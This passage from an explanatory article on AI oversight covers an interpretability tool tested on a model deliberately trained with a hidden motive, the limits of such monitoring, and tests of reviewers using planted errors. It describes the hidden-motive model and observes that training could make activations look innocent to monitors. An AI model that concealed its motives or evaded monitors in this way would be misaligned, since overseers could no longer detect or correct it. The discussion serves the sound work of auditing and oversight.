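Anthropic also tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. The auditors were AI agents without access to the training data. They identified the motive 12 to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. That is a large relative improvement, but they still failed at least 85% of the time, so an audit that found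 nothing would offer little reassurance. People reading the same descriptions might do better or worse.

The tool's descriptions are often hard to confirm. It sometimes invents details, and in one case it reported a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. A reader can catch that kind of error by checking the original text, but can't check claims about the model's internal reasoning this way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods. Running the tool on every token of a long transcript is also impractical because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation.

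Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in its monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Training a model to produce activations with innocent descriptions could make the tools even less reliable, for the same reason that penalising written reasoning made that reasoning less reliable.

### Testing the whole process with planted errors

Oversight that relies on people reading explanations is more likely to work when organisations test it regularly. They can mix outputs with known errors into the normal workload and count how many of those errors reviewers catch. This tests the detector, the display and the reviewer together, and the result doesn't depend on whether reviewers like the display.

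Such a test needs enough errors to estimate the detection rate precisely. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for their detection rate is about 58% to 92%. If they catch 80 of 100, it is about 71% to 87%. Including outputs without errors shows whether reviewers are catching more errors only because they reject more outputs overall.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many errors reviewers have missed. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and eight of the model's own, the model probably made about ten, so about two remain. This assumes that both kinds are equally hard to catch. If reviewers actually catch only 40% of the model's own errors, the eight they caught came from about 20, and about 12 remain. The planted errors should therefore include confident mistakes, omissions and errors that the detector is known to miss. The contractors who tested CriticGPT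 similarly inserted bugs that an AI critic had missed at least once.

Planting errors may also help when real errors are rare. In the earlier example with a 1% error rate, adding 40 faulty outputs to the 1,000 would raise the share of flags that are right from 7.5% to 29%, if the detector caught planted errors as often as real ones. Finding errors more often when they investigate flags could help keep reviewers alert. However, they would also spend time on outputs that nobody needs, and someone would have to remove every planted error before the work is used.
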